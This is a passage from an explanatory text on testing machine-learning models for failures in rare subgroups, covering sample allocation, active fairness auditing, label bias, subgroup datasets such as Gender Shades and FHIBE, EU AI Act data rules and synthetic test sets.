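### Dividing a fixed number of labels between groups

Suppose a tester can label 1,000 examples from a population of three groups, with shares of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the model's accuracy is near 80% in each. The records show who belongs to which group. Proportional allocation gives each group its share of the labels, so the smallest group gets 10. Equal allocation gives each group 333. A compromise makes each group's allocation proportional to the square root of its share. The standard errors below are in percentage points.

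| Allocation | Labels per group | Error, 9% group | Error, 1% group | Error, overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 900, 90, 10 | 4.2 | 12.6 | 1.3 |
| Square root of share | 703, 223, 74 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Equal | 333 each | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Unless the allocation is proportional, the tester has to calculate overall accuracy by multiplying each group's accuracy by its share *W* of the population and adding the results. If the model were right for 50% of the smallest group and 80% of each of the other two, a plain average over three samples of equal size would be 70%, while the true overall accuracy would be 79.7%.

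The variance of the reweighted figure is the sum of *W*²σ²/*n* over the groups, where *W* is the group's weight, σ² is *p*(1 − *p*) for the group, and *n* is its number of labels. The largest group contributes most of this sum because its weight is 0.9. Equal allocation reduces that group's labels by almost two-thirds, so the error on overall accuracy rises from 1.3 to 2.0 points.

Neyman allocation minimises this variance for a fixed total number of labels. One more label in a group reduces the variance by about *W*²σ²/*n*², and the total is smallest when an extra label would bring the same reduction in every group. This requires *n* to be proportional to *W*σ, so larger groups and groups with more variable results get more labels. When accuracy is the same in every group, the allocation is proportional to group size. If accuracy in the smallest group were 50%, that group would get 12 labels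 instead of 10. The best allocation for estimating overall accuracy therefore barely improves the estimate for a rare group compared with proportional allocation.

A failure hypothesis compares one subgroup with everybody else, and the two results count equally in the comparison. The variance of the difference between them is the sum of σ²/*n* for the two groups. For a fixed number of labels, it is smallest when each group's *n* is proportional to its σ alone. If a model is right for 60% of the subgroup and 90% of other people, the best split of 1,000 labels gives 620 to the subgroup, and the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points. With 500 labels each it is 2.6 points, so an equal split is nearly as good and doesn't require guessing the model's accuracy on each group in advance. If examples from the two groups differ in cost, the best *n* is proportional to σ divided by the square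 root of the cost per example. When σ is the same for both groups and a subgroup example costs 100 times as much as any other, the best split has one subgroup example for every ten others.

For a single named group, it is simpler to choose the number of labels from the statistical power needed. If overall accuracy is 80%, detecting a 10-point shortfall with 80% power takes 137 examples, by the earlier calculation. The tester can give the smallest group 137 of the 1,000 labels and divide the other 863 among the larger groups in proportion to their size, and the error on overall accuracy stays at 1.3 points. If an existing test set already gives the overall accuracy precisely, every new label can go to the subgroup.

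These plans take far more work when the tester doesn't know in advance who belongs to the group. Finding 333 members of the smallest group means screening about 33,000 people, and finding 137 means screening about 14,000.

### Searching an unlabelled pool with a description

Software can reduce the screening by putting likely members of the subgroup first. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, a tool that does this for images. The tester types a description, such as "stop sign", and AdaVision fetches the nearest images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images. To find them, it uses CLIP, a model that represents texts and images as points in the same space. AdaVision then runs the model under test on these images, and the tester marks a few results as passed, failed or off-topic.

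The next search combines the description with the failures found so far. The tool picks up to three of the marked images, preferring failures, and averages their points with random weights. It then moves a random distance from that average towards the description's point, and the images nearest the resulting point become the next batch. Small classifiers trained on the tester's marks rank likely failures first and off-topic images last. They train in less than a second, so the tool retrains them after every round. GPT-3 suggests further descriptions.

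Gao and colleagues asked 40 people with graduate-level training in machine learning to look for failures in leading image models. Each person spent 15 to 20 minutes with the full tool and the same amount of time with a version that searched only by description. Gao and colleagues report that participants found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve of the 40 found at least two distinct failing groups with it, while only one did with the simpler version. Participants discovered, for example, that Google's object detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow.

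AdaVision is good for finding a suspect group, but its results can't be used to measure how badly the model does on that group. Each round steers the search towards failures, so failures tend to make up a growing share of the retrieved images even though the model hasn't changed. Searching by description alone avoids this problem, but the images that best match the phrase "stop sign" are probably clear, typical ones, and a sign half-buried in snow may rank too low to appear.

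### Weighting examples by their chance of selection

A tester can correct for this kind of distortion by recording each example's chance of selection and weighting the results accordingly. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 images of stop signs, 100 of them in snow, and the model misses 50% of the snowy signs and 6% of the others. Its failure rate on the pool is 10.4%. A tester who labels 50 random images of each kind will see, on average, 25 + 3 = 28 failures in 100. Each snowy image had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so it counts as 2 images. Each of the others had a 1 in 18 chance, so it counts as 18. The weighted count is 25 × 2 + 3 × 18 = 104 failures in 1,000 images, which matches the pool's 10.4% failure rate.

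Let *y* be 1 if the model fails on an example and 0 if it doesn't, and let *q* be the example's chance of selection. Adding up *y*/*q* over the sample and dividing by the size of the pool gives an unbiased estimate of the model's failure rate on the pool, because each example in the pool contributes *y*/*q* with probability *q*, which averages to *y*.

This works only if every example has some chance of selection and the tester knows that chance. A rule that always takes the top-ranked examples gives the rest no chance, and weighting can't correct for examples that could never be selected. Very small chances also make the estimate unstable, because a failure with a 1 in 500 chance of selection counts as 500 failures if it is selected and none if it is not.

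As with a cut-off chosen from the data, it is safest to use the search only to choose a rule for the subgroup, such as "stop signs partly covered by snow", and then to test the model on a fresh random sample of matching images.

### Audits that choose their queries

Outside testers of a commercial model may have to pay for every prediction. Several methods reduce the number of predictions they need by choosing each query based on earlier answers. Paying for predictions is a separate expense from obtaining labelled data on people, which testers of a rare subgroup usually lack.

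*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) develops the theory for demographic parity, measured as the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive a positive prediction. An auditor can measure this gap without knowing whether the predictions are correct, so the "labels" in the paper are the model's own predictions. The auditor starts with plenty of unlabelled people from both groups and a class of candidate models that must include the real one, such as all linear classifiers. Each query gives the real model's prediction for one person, and the auditor drops the candidates that predict differently for that person. The auditor can then calculate the gap for each remaining candidate. Once the largest and smallest of these gaps differ by no more than 2ε, their midpoint is within ε of the true gap.

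The ideal query leaves the fewest further queries in the worst case, but Yan and Zhang show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can closely approximate that number. Their practical algorithm fits a guess at the real model to the answers so far. It then looks for a small set of people such that, if the guess is right about all of them, every remaining candidate has nearly the same gap. The auditor queries the real model on this set. If the guess is right about everyone in it, the audit is finished. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the mistakes to improve the guess and tries again.

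Random sampling needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², which is 10,000 when ε is one percentage point, ignoring constant factors. Yan and Zhang give an active method that needs only about *d* queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, for a linear classifier with *d* inputs that are normally distributed within each group. This advantage can disappear for more flexible models. When the complexity of the candidate class is far above 1/ε², as it easily is for large neural networks, random sampling is sometimes close to the best possible method.

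The theory also assumes that neither group is a negligible part of the population. One way to audit a model is to reconstruct it and measure the gap between the groups on the reconstruction. The result is within ε of the true gap if the reconstruction differs from the real model for at most a share *p*ε of people, where *p* is the smaller group's share of the population. If that group is 1% of the population and ε is 5 percentage points, the reconstruction can differ from the real model for at most 1 person in 2,000.

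Yan and Zhang tested their algorithm on logistic regression models for two small datasets, one on reoffending (COMPAS) and one on students' performance, with 20 to 120 queries. For every number of queries, it narrowed the range of possible gaps more than random sampling did. A narrow range also protects against a company that swaps its model after the audit. If the new model belongs to the same class and produces the same outputs for the audit's queries, its gap must lie in the same range.

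*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) adapted the approach to large language models. Its method, BAFA, estimates the difference in AUC between two groups, using a dataset that already contains everyone's true label and group. BAFA first queries the large model on a small sample and trains two much smaller language models to match its scores within a set tolerance. One is trained to have the highest AUC gap the tolerance allows, and the other the lowest. BAFA then queries the large model on the examples where the smaller models disagree most, retrains the smaller models, and repeats until their AUC gaps are close together. Selecting examples this way would distort the estimate, so BAFA corrects for it using the dataset's mix of groups and labels.

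Hartmann and colleagues counted the queries needed to bring the average error down to 0.02:

| Method | Hate-speech detector | GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling within groups | 5,956 | 1,748 |
| Imitation models with randomly chosen queries | 457 | 512 |
| BAFA | 144 | 340 |

Most of the saving comes from the imitation models, since choosing the queries reduces their number by a further factor of only 3.2 for the detector and 1.5 for GPT-4.1-mini. The detector was also an easy case because the researchers had trained it on deliberately flipped labels, which gave it an AUC gap of about 0.14. The gaps for GPT-4.1-mini were between 0.02 and 0.045, so an error of 0.02 is as large as the smallest of them. BAFA did worse than random sampling on GPT-4.1-mini for the first 100 to 120 queries, probably because the imitation models differ so much from it. BAFA's intervals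 also contained the true gap less often than for the detector, and Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating them as guarantees in such cases.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a query for auditing several groups at once that reveals less about the model. The auditor submits one person from every group, and the model's owner returns only the differences between their predictions. For two loan applicants, the answer is 0 if both get the same decision, and 1 or −1 if only one gets the loan. The algorithm, *k*-ALeBi, keeps a set of candidate rules for these differences, called bias probes. It draws combinations of people at random and submits only those on which the remaining candidates disagree. At the end, it uses any surviving candidate to compute the largest average difference between two groups.

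The saving from choosing queries depends on the candidates. Some classes contain a reference candidate and an unlimited number of others, each differing from it on a single, different combination. To rule out all the others, an auditor would have to ask about every one of those combinations, so choosing queries gives no advantage.

After 1,000 queries, *k*-ALeBi generally had a smaller error than direct sampling or reconstruction on the COMPAS data, the student data and a German credit dataset with four groups. Reconstruction could still be exact when the real model was among its candidates. On COMPAS, *k*-ALeBi and Yan and Zhang's algorithm had errors of 0.00002 and 0.00005, a difference of no practical importance.

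Ajarra and Basu also tested the case where an owner falsifies answers with a probability of 40%. A robust version of the algorithm queries many similar combinations and takes the most common answer. Its error on one COMPAS model was 0.021, compared with 0.019 without falsification. At that rate of falsification, their theoretical bound on the number of queries is more than 50 times higher.

Reducing the number of model queries helps little when a subgroup is rare. A tester with 30 labelled members can query the model on all of them, and the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 30 people. Measuring demographic parity also can't show whether a model performs worse on a subgroup, because the model can give two groups the same share of positive predictions and still be much less accurate for one of them.

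### Testing thousands of groups with one sample

Eighteen yes-or-no attributes define 262,144 intersectional subgroups, too many to sample one by one. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) prove in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* that detecting the largest gap between any group's rate of, say, false positives and the average rate takes a number of random examples proportional to the number of groups. With 50,000 examples and more than about 200,000 groups of equal size, any test for a gap of 10 percentage points gives the wrong answer at least 45% of the time.

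They therefore test an easier quantity, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a term from finance for the average of the worst outcomes. The auditor gives each group a weight, such as its share of the population, takes the groups with the largest gaps until they make up a share 1 − α of the total weight, and averages their gaps. With α = 0.9 this is the average gap in the worst tenth, and with α = 0 it is the average over all groups. As α approaches 1, it becomes the gap of the single worst group.

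The test uses the variance of the rates across groups, which is zero if every group has the same rate and is never less than (1 − α) times the square of the CVaR. Estimating the variance requires the square of each group's rate. That square is the chance that two random members of the group both have the outcome, so the sample needs at least two people from a group to estimate it. A random sample of *n* people from *G* equal groups contains about *n*²/(2*G*) pairs from the same group. Pairs become plentiful once *n* is well above √*G*, so the required sample size grows with the square root of the number of groups.

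Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose two ways to draw the sample. Weighted sampling draws people independently, with each group's chance proportional to its weight raised to the power 2/3, so small groups get more than their usual share. Attribute-specific sampling draws groups at random and takes two people from each group drawn. Both methods divide a group's contribution by its chance of supplying enough people, similar to the weighting in the stop-sign example.

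With attribute-specific sampling, the required number of examples no longer depends on the number of groups, provided that no group has a large weight. It is a constant times 1/(ε⁴(1 − α)²), where ε is the CVaR to be detected. For a gap of 10 points in the worst tenth (ε = 0.1, 1 − α = 0.1), this is a million times the constant, so the bound is of little practical use. The method did much better in a simulation with 1,024 equal groups, where it was almost perfect with 100 examples. But the simulated failure was very large, with a rate of 5% in a fifth of the groups and 50% in the rest.

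If only one of the 1,024 groups had such a gap, the CVaR at α = 0.9 would average it with about 100 groups that had almost none, giving half a percentage point. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could overlook a uniquely rare group. The test suits an auditor who wants to know whether a model treats many small groups unequally, but a tester who suspects a gap in one particular group still needs examples from it.

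### When the labels are biased

Collecting more examples reduces sampling error, but it can't correct labels that are wrong more often in one group than in another. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky call this label bias in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022).

Labels can be less accurate for some groups because they measure something other than what they are meant to. An algorithm widely used in American healthcare used patients' costs as a measure of their medical needs. Black patients often had lower costs than white patients with similar needs, so the algorithm put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones. Instruments can also be less accurate for some groups. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Human judgement is another source of error. Annotators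 were more likely to mark tweets as offensive if the tweets appeared to be in African American English.

Labelling errors can make a model look less accurate in a subgroup than it is. Suppose a model is right for 90% of people in every group, and all the labels are correct except in one subgroup, where 20% are wrong. If the answer is yes or no and the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the measured accuracy in that subgroup is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, which is 16 points too low. With 25 labels, the margin of error is ±17 points, so a careful tester would reserve judgement. Collecting 1,000 labels with the same error rate narrows the margin to ±3 points and makes the false gap look certain.

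Li and colleagues studied adaptive collection of training data, using simulations and real datasets, and found that collecting more examples with biased labels could make a model's bias worse. They also found that comparing groups' measured performance could identify the wrong group as disadvantaged. Targeted collection for testing carries a similar risk, because a tester who keeps labeling examples from the group with the worst measured accuracy may spend the budget on the group with the worst labels.

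Li and colleagues point out that nobody can detect label bias from the data alone, because it depends on what the label should represent. The tester has to decide what that is, then pay for a better measurement of it, such as a blood test instead of a pulse oximeter reading. In the example above, 100 accurate labels from the subgroup would give an estimate with a standard error of 3 points, while 1,000 existing labels give one that is wrong by about 16 points.

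## Datasets collected to test particular groups

In 2017, the standard test sets for face-analysis software did not record skin tone, so researchers could not easily check whether the software made more mistakes on darker-skinned women. IJB-A, a US government benchmark designed to be geographically diverse, covered 500 public figures, only about 22 of them darker-skinned women. Researchers have since filled gaps like this in several ways, including downloading official portraits and paying people in more than 80 countries for their photographs.

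### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. Earlier studies had found more errors on women's faces but had little data on skin tone. One US government evaluation used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose six countries whose parliaments had many women, three African (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic (Iceland, Finland and Sweden). The portraits were on government websites under permissive licences, so the researchers did not have to recruit anyone. About 270 of the politicians were darker-skinned women.

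Three annotators, including the researchers, labelled gender and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types, and counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Using two broad groups reduces the effect of small errors in judging skin type from a photograph. They inferred gender from names, titles such as "Ms" and appearance.

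These were the error rates in the spring of 2017, in per cent:

| Classifier | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The paper's error rates must be the share of each group that the classifier got wrong, because their average, weighted by group size, matches the overall error rates. The paper defines the error rate differently, as one minus the positive predictive value, which would normally mean the share of "female" or "male" verdicts that were wrong. The margin of error for the roughly 270 darker-skinned women is 5 or 6 points, far smaller than the gaps between groups.

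The Face++ results show why sex and skin tone needed to be tested in combination. Compared with lighter men, the error rate was 5.2 points higher for lighter women and slightly lower for darker men. The rate for darker women was 34.5%, far above the roughly 6% expected from adding those two differences together. A pooling method that had separate effects for sex and skin tone, and data on few darker women, would have greatly underestimated this rate.

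All three companies released new versions of their classifiers within seven months of the audit. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the new versions on the same portraits in August 2018 and found that the error rate for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested classifiers from two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos, which had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker women.

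A commentary in Communications of the ACM points out this contrast, which suggests that publicity from the audit, not just general progress, led to the improvement. But Buolamwini and Gebru had made the portraits downloadable, so companies could have tuned their software to those images. Testing on new photographs would show more reliably how much the software had improved for darker-skinned women in general.

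These error rates describe software from 2017 and 2018, and later studies have mostly measured other things. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) tested Amazon's classifier and two others, InsightFace and DeepFace, and found higher error rates for women in its "unattractive" group than in its "attractive" group. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites a large 2019 US government evaluation of face recognition, which matches photographs of the same person. In that evaluation, false positive rates differed between demographic groups by orders of magnitude.

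### Diverse Dermatology Images

Researchers who wanted to test whether skin-disease models work on dark skin needed images with both varied skin tones and trustworthy diagnoses. The ISIC collection had cancers that pathologists had confirmed by examining tissue under a microscope, but it lacked diverse skin tones. Fitzpatrick 17k drew on online atlases, and no pathologist had confirmed the cancers in it.

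*Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), the first public dataset with both diverse skin tones and confirmed diagnoses. It is small, with 656 images according to the preprint. If half of them showed dark skin, an accuracy of 80% on that half would have a margin of error of about 4 points, and the margin would be wider for uncommon diseases on dark skin.

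Leading models had substantial limitations on these images, particularly on dark skin and uncommon diseases. Dermatologists, who often label such datasets, also did worse on both. The confirmed diagnoses are therefore important, because labels that dermatologists gave by eye would have been least reliable in the subgroup being tested.

Further training on DDI images closed the models' performance gap between light and dark skin, which suggests that a shortage of suitable training images was a large part of the cause. Images used for training can't also be used for testing, so a team with only a few hundred has to decide how many to use to fix the model and how many to keep for checking the fix.

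Skin-tone gaps persist in more recent models. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) tested three classifiers and found accuracy gaps of 5 to 8 points when it divided patients into three skin-tone groups, and 10 to 12 points with six. For one classifier, the gap in the true positive rate (the share of positive cases a model finds) rose from 26 to 35 points.

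Finer groups can reveal a failure that broader ones average away, but part of any increase in the gap between the best and worst group accuracies is automatic. A broad group's accuracy always lies between the accuracies of its parts, so splitting groups can never narrow the gap. Smaller groups also have more sampling error, which tends to widen it further.

### SCIN

Images collected in clinics come from people who decided to seek care and could get it. To reach others, Google and Stanford Medicine used search advertisements to build the Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN). *Creating an Empirical Dermatology Dataset Through Crowdsourcing with Web Search Advertisements* describes the recruitment, which ran from March to November 2023. People in the United States who searched for skin problems on a mobile device saw an advertisement inviting them to contribute. Adults who consented online could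 then submit photographs and details of their symptoms and demographics. Dermatologists later labelled the conditions from these submissions.

The first release of Google Research's SCIN dataset had 10,408 images from 5,033 contributions. *SCIN* reports that over 97.5% of the contributions were genuine images of skin conditions.

SCIN was collected to test a recruitment method rather than a particular model, so, unlike Gender Shades, it has no main finding about a model's failures. In *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*, Ward and colleagues (2024) conclude that the advertisements worked and that the dataset fills important gaps in images of common skin conditions. The method is more limited for rare conditions because an advertisement can recruit only people who have the condition, search for it and are willing to send a photograph. Targeting narrower searches might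 help, but only for patients who know what to search for.

Google Research acknowledges that the mix of contributors may differ from the population. Some groups have more skin disease, look up health information online more often or are more willing to take part in research. Weighting can't fully correct for this, because nobody knows each person's chance of clicking an advertisement and sending a photograph.

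### FHIBE

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is a general test set for software that analyses images of people, including programs that detect faces, estimate body poses or check whether two photographs show the same person. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* argues that some developers had not checked for bias at all because they lacked responsibly collected images.

*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes how a company collected 10,318 images of 1,981 people, starting in April 2023. The company considered ten data vendors, gave six a trial and hired four. The vendors recruited adults, who signed consent forms and received at least their local minimum wage. Participants took new photographs or submitted old ones taken with a digital device released in 2011 or later.

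Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone because these are hard to judge from a photograph. The vendors' 296 annotators marked the positions of faces, bodies and joints, and 184 quality-assurance workers checked the results. The checkers could catch systematic errors in the self-reported details but could not verify a person's age or ancestry.

Sony asked for roughly equal numbers of people in 50 intersectional groups based on age, pronouns and ancestry, but did not get them. Younger people and people of African and Asian ancestry are overrepresented, while older people and people with lighter skin are underrepresented.

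Even if the dataset had been perfectly balanced, each group would have had only about 40 people, with about 206 images between them. Those images would be equivalent to between 40 and 206 independent examples, and detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% requires 86 such examples. A large, expensive benchmark can therefore be too small to test a single intersectional group, although it works well for broader groups such as everyone over a certain age.

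FHIBE's makers compared it with 27 existing datasets and, according to a Nature Asia press summary, believe it can uncover a wider variety of biases than was previously possible. Its usefulness for testing a suspected failure depends on whether the released data include the relevant attribute. To protect participants' privacy, Sony publishes their disabilities and pregnancies only as totals, so an outside tester who suspects that a pose estimator fails on disabled people can't use those data to select the subgroup.

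### Cost, consent and who is missing

| Dataset | Size | Source of photographs | Source of the main labels | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | 1,270 people | parliament websites | a dermatologist, for skin type | people who are not politicians, casual photographs |
| DDI | 656 images | clinical records | pathologists, for diagnosis | conditions that doctors rarely biopsy |
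| SCIN | 10,408 images | US adults who answered a search advertisement | dermatologists, for diagnosis | people who do not search online or choose not to contribute |
| FHIBE | 10,318 images | paid participants | participants, for age, ancestry and skin tone | residents of excluded places, people with little English |

Gender Shades was probably the cheapest of these, since the photographs already existed and the main work was labelling them. Buolamwini and Gebru relied on open licences instead of asking the politicians for permission, and they acknowledge that they did not address consent. That approach works for public figures but would be much harder to defend for patients or private individuals. It also limits testers to groups that are well represented among public figures.

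FHIBE is the most thorough on consent, and its makers describe the work as challenging and expensive. The dataset was published about two and a half years after collection began. SCIN gathered a similar number of images in under nine months without hiring vendors to recruit people, but it required less from its contributors and needed dermatologists to interpret what they sent.

Consent and privacy rules also affect who ends up in a dataset. FHIBE excluded residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions, and four US states (California, Illinois, Texas and Washington) whose privacy or biometric laws probably explain their exclusion. Participants also had to answer two of three English questions correctly, because all the materials were in English. Although its participants came from more than 80 countries, FHIBE may therefore be a poor guide to how models perform on people in those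 countries who speak no English, and who may be older, poorer or more rural than those who took part.

People who consent to appear in a dataset may still be identifiable. Sony withheld participants' names and email addresses and obscured bystanders, but participants' faces are public and, according to the datasheet, anonymity cannot be guaranteed. The risk is likely to be greatest for members of rare subgroups, because only a few people may share the same combination of unusual attributes.

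### When the collection method creates the gap

A measured gap between two groups can come from the way someone collected the examples. Suppose that a skin-disease model is right for 92% of photographs from clinic cameras and 76% of photographs from phones, whatever the patient's skin tone. A dataset has equal numbers of light-skinned and dark-skinned patients, but clinics took 80% of the photographs of light skin and only 30% of those of dark skin. The measured accuracies are:

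light skin: 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 76% = 88.8%

dark skin: 0.3 × 92% + 0.7 × 76% = 80.8%

The gap is 8 points, although skin tone has no effect on this model. This is confounding, in which a second factor, here the type of camera, differs between the groups and also affects the result. Balancing the number of people in each group doesn't remove it, and collecting more photographs in the same way only makes the gap look more certain. Confounding can also hide a real failure if the group on which the model does worse happens to have better photographs.

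Gender Shades was vulnerable to this problem because skin tone and country were correlated. Of the 589 darker-skinned politicians, 570 were from African parliaments, and the portraits from Europe tended to be sharper, with less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose 437 portraits were consistent in pose and lighting and included 91 lighter-skinned people. The error rates for darker-skinned women there were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, while all three classifiers were correct for every lighter-skinned woman.

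The check is persuasive, even though it included only about 27 lighter women. Classifying all of them correctly rules out error rates above about 11%, which is less than half the lowest rate for darker women. The check shows that differences between countries' photographs do not explain the gap, but it does not show that skin tone itself is the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru note that darker skin may be associated with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender, such as hairstyles, that were rare in the classifiers' training data.

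Comparing only similar people in this way quickly reduces the number of examples. The full dataset had nearly 300 lighter-skinned women, but fewer than a tenth of them were in the South African part. Also matching people by age would have left almost nobody.

Confounding is especially likely when a tester collects new examples only from the subgroup and compares them with an old test set for everybody else. The two sets may differ in camera, hospital, year and disease mix. Limiting new collection to the subgroup is therefore safe only if the new examples come from the same source as the old ones. Otherwise, the tester should also use the new method to collect some examples from people outside the subgroup. If the model does equally badly on those, the collection method is a more likely cause of the errors than the subgroup itself.

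The mix of diseases in a dataset can affect results as much as the camera does. DDI includes only conditions that a doctor had decided to biopsy, whereas SCIN was designed to reach people early, possibly before they had seen a doctor. A model trained to recognise cancers might do well on DDI and badly on SCIN for reasons unrelated to skin tone. Comparing light skin in one dataset with dark skin in the other would therefore confuse the effect of skin tone with that of disease mix.

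Lighting can also distort skin-tone labels. *TrueSkin* (2025) gives examples of tan skin that looks light because of reflections and brown skin that looks dark because of backlighting. Most of the general-purpose AI models it tested chose the correct skin tone from six options only 40–50% of the time. If annotators label people in dim photographs as dark-skinned, and a classifier does badly on dim photographs, the classifier will seem to do badly on dark skin. Self-reported skin tone, as in FHIBE, avoids this problem.

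Randomly mislabelling people's groups makes the measured performance gap between groups smaller than the true one. If 20% of the people in each of two labelled groups really belong to the other, a true gap of 20 points will appear as 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 12 points. A tester could then miss the failure even with a sample large enough to detect a 20-point gap.

Whether to remove a confounder depends on what the tester wants to know. If dark-skinned patients will also rely more on phone photographs when the model is in use, the 8-point gap in the example is a real difference in the service they receive, and a representative sample should reflect it. A matched comparison helps to find the cause. In this case it would show that the remedy is to improve performance on phone photographs rather than to add training images of dark skin.

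### Sensitive data under the EU's AI Act

Testing a model on a subgroup requires knowing who belongs to it, and the law restricts some of that information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data. According to the notes to the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, these include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions, trade-union membership, genetic data, health data and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not on the list, so they are easier to use. A photograph of a skin disease can count as health data, and a record of skin tone may reveal ethnic origin.

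Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, process special categories of data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and kept the same safeguards.

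The text published by the European Union allows the processing only where it is "strictly necessary" and all of these conditions hold:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias effectively.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
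- The provider controls and documents access, and only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

The amendment also extended the exception to deployers (organisations that use an AI system) and to providers of systems and models that are not high-risk. These groups can use it only for bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to illegal discrimination, and the article states that they have no duty to look for such bias. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the "strictly necessary" test, according to the National Law Review,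 and the final text applies it to everyone.

Companies can already rely on Article 4a because it is in a part of the Act that now applies. It is meant to help providers of high-risk systems meet requirements such as checking their data for bias, but those requirements don't start until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A separate proposal to change the GDPR was still under negotiation in late 2026. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that EU governments agreed their position on it in October.

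Some of the conditions make it harder to test rare subgroups. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop hospitals from pooling their few records of a rare group, or a company from giving such records to an outside auditor. Exchanging only group averages and counts may avoid this problem, although an average over two or three people can still reveal something about them. The deletion rule makes it hard to keep a test set for future versions of a model, so a company may have to collect the same attributes again.

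These conditions apply to testers who rely on the exception. The GDPR also allows sensitive data to be used for a stated purpose if people explicitly consent, which makes a benchmark collected with consent easier to keep and share. But a company testing a model on existing customers or patients often doesn't have this consent, and if it asks, too few members of a rare group may agree. To use Article 4a instead, the company has to explain why synthetic data would not be enough, which requires some evidence of how well a synthetic test would work.

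## Synthetic test sets from a generator fitted to scarce data

A tester with 20 records from a subgroup can fit a generator to the whole test set and use it to produce thousands more. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to do this for tabular data, called 3S Testing, short for synthetic data for subgroup and shift testing. A shift is a change in the population, such as a rise in average age. The method needs no data beyond the test set, so the main added requirement is computing time. Tuning the generator took less than five minutes for four of the paper's five datasets and 38 minutes for the largest.

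### The steps of 3S Testing

The tester first fits a conditional generator to all the records in the test set, including their labels. A conditional generator lets the tester fix some columns, such as race and age, and fills in the rest. The experiments used CTGAN, which trains two neural networks together. One produces artificial records, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. As the second network improves, the first has to produce more realistic records. The researchers chose CTGAN's settings by comparing its output with real records held back from training.

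The tester then generates many records that belong to the subgroup. In the experiments, each subgroup got as many synthetic records as the largest subgroup had real ones. The tester runs the model on them and calculates its accuracy:

*A* = (1/*N*) Σ *M*(*f*(*x*), *y*)

Here *f* is the model under test, *x* is a synthetic person's characteristics, *y* is the label the generator gave that person, *N* is the number of synthetic records, and *M* is 1 if the prediction matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. This is the ordinary formula for accuracy applied to synthetic records. Since the labels are synthetic too, the result can be right only if the generator has learned how labels depend on characteristics in this subgroup.

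Generators make errors, so the last step is to repeat the process with *K* generators. All are fitted to the same test set, but each starts from different random values. If *Aₖ* is the accuracy measured with generator *k*, the final estimate and its variance are:

μ = (1/*K*) Σ *Aₖ*

σ² = Σ (*Aₖ* − μ)²/(*K* − 1)

The interval is μ ± 2σ. If five generators give accuracies of 78%, 80%, 81%, 83% and 83%, the mean μ is 81%, the standard deviation σ is 2.1 points, and the interval runs from about 77% to 85%. The idea of using several generators comes from *Synthetic Data, Real Errors* (van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar, 2023), which found that analyses that treat synthetic data as real often don't hold for real data, and that an ensemble of generators helps most with minority classes and sparse regions of the data.

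### Accuracy of the synthetic estimates

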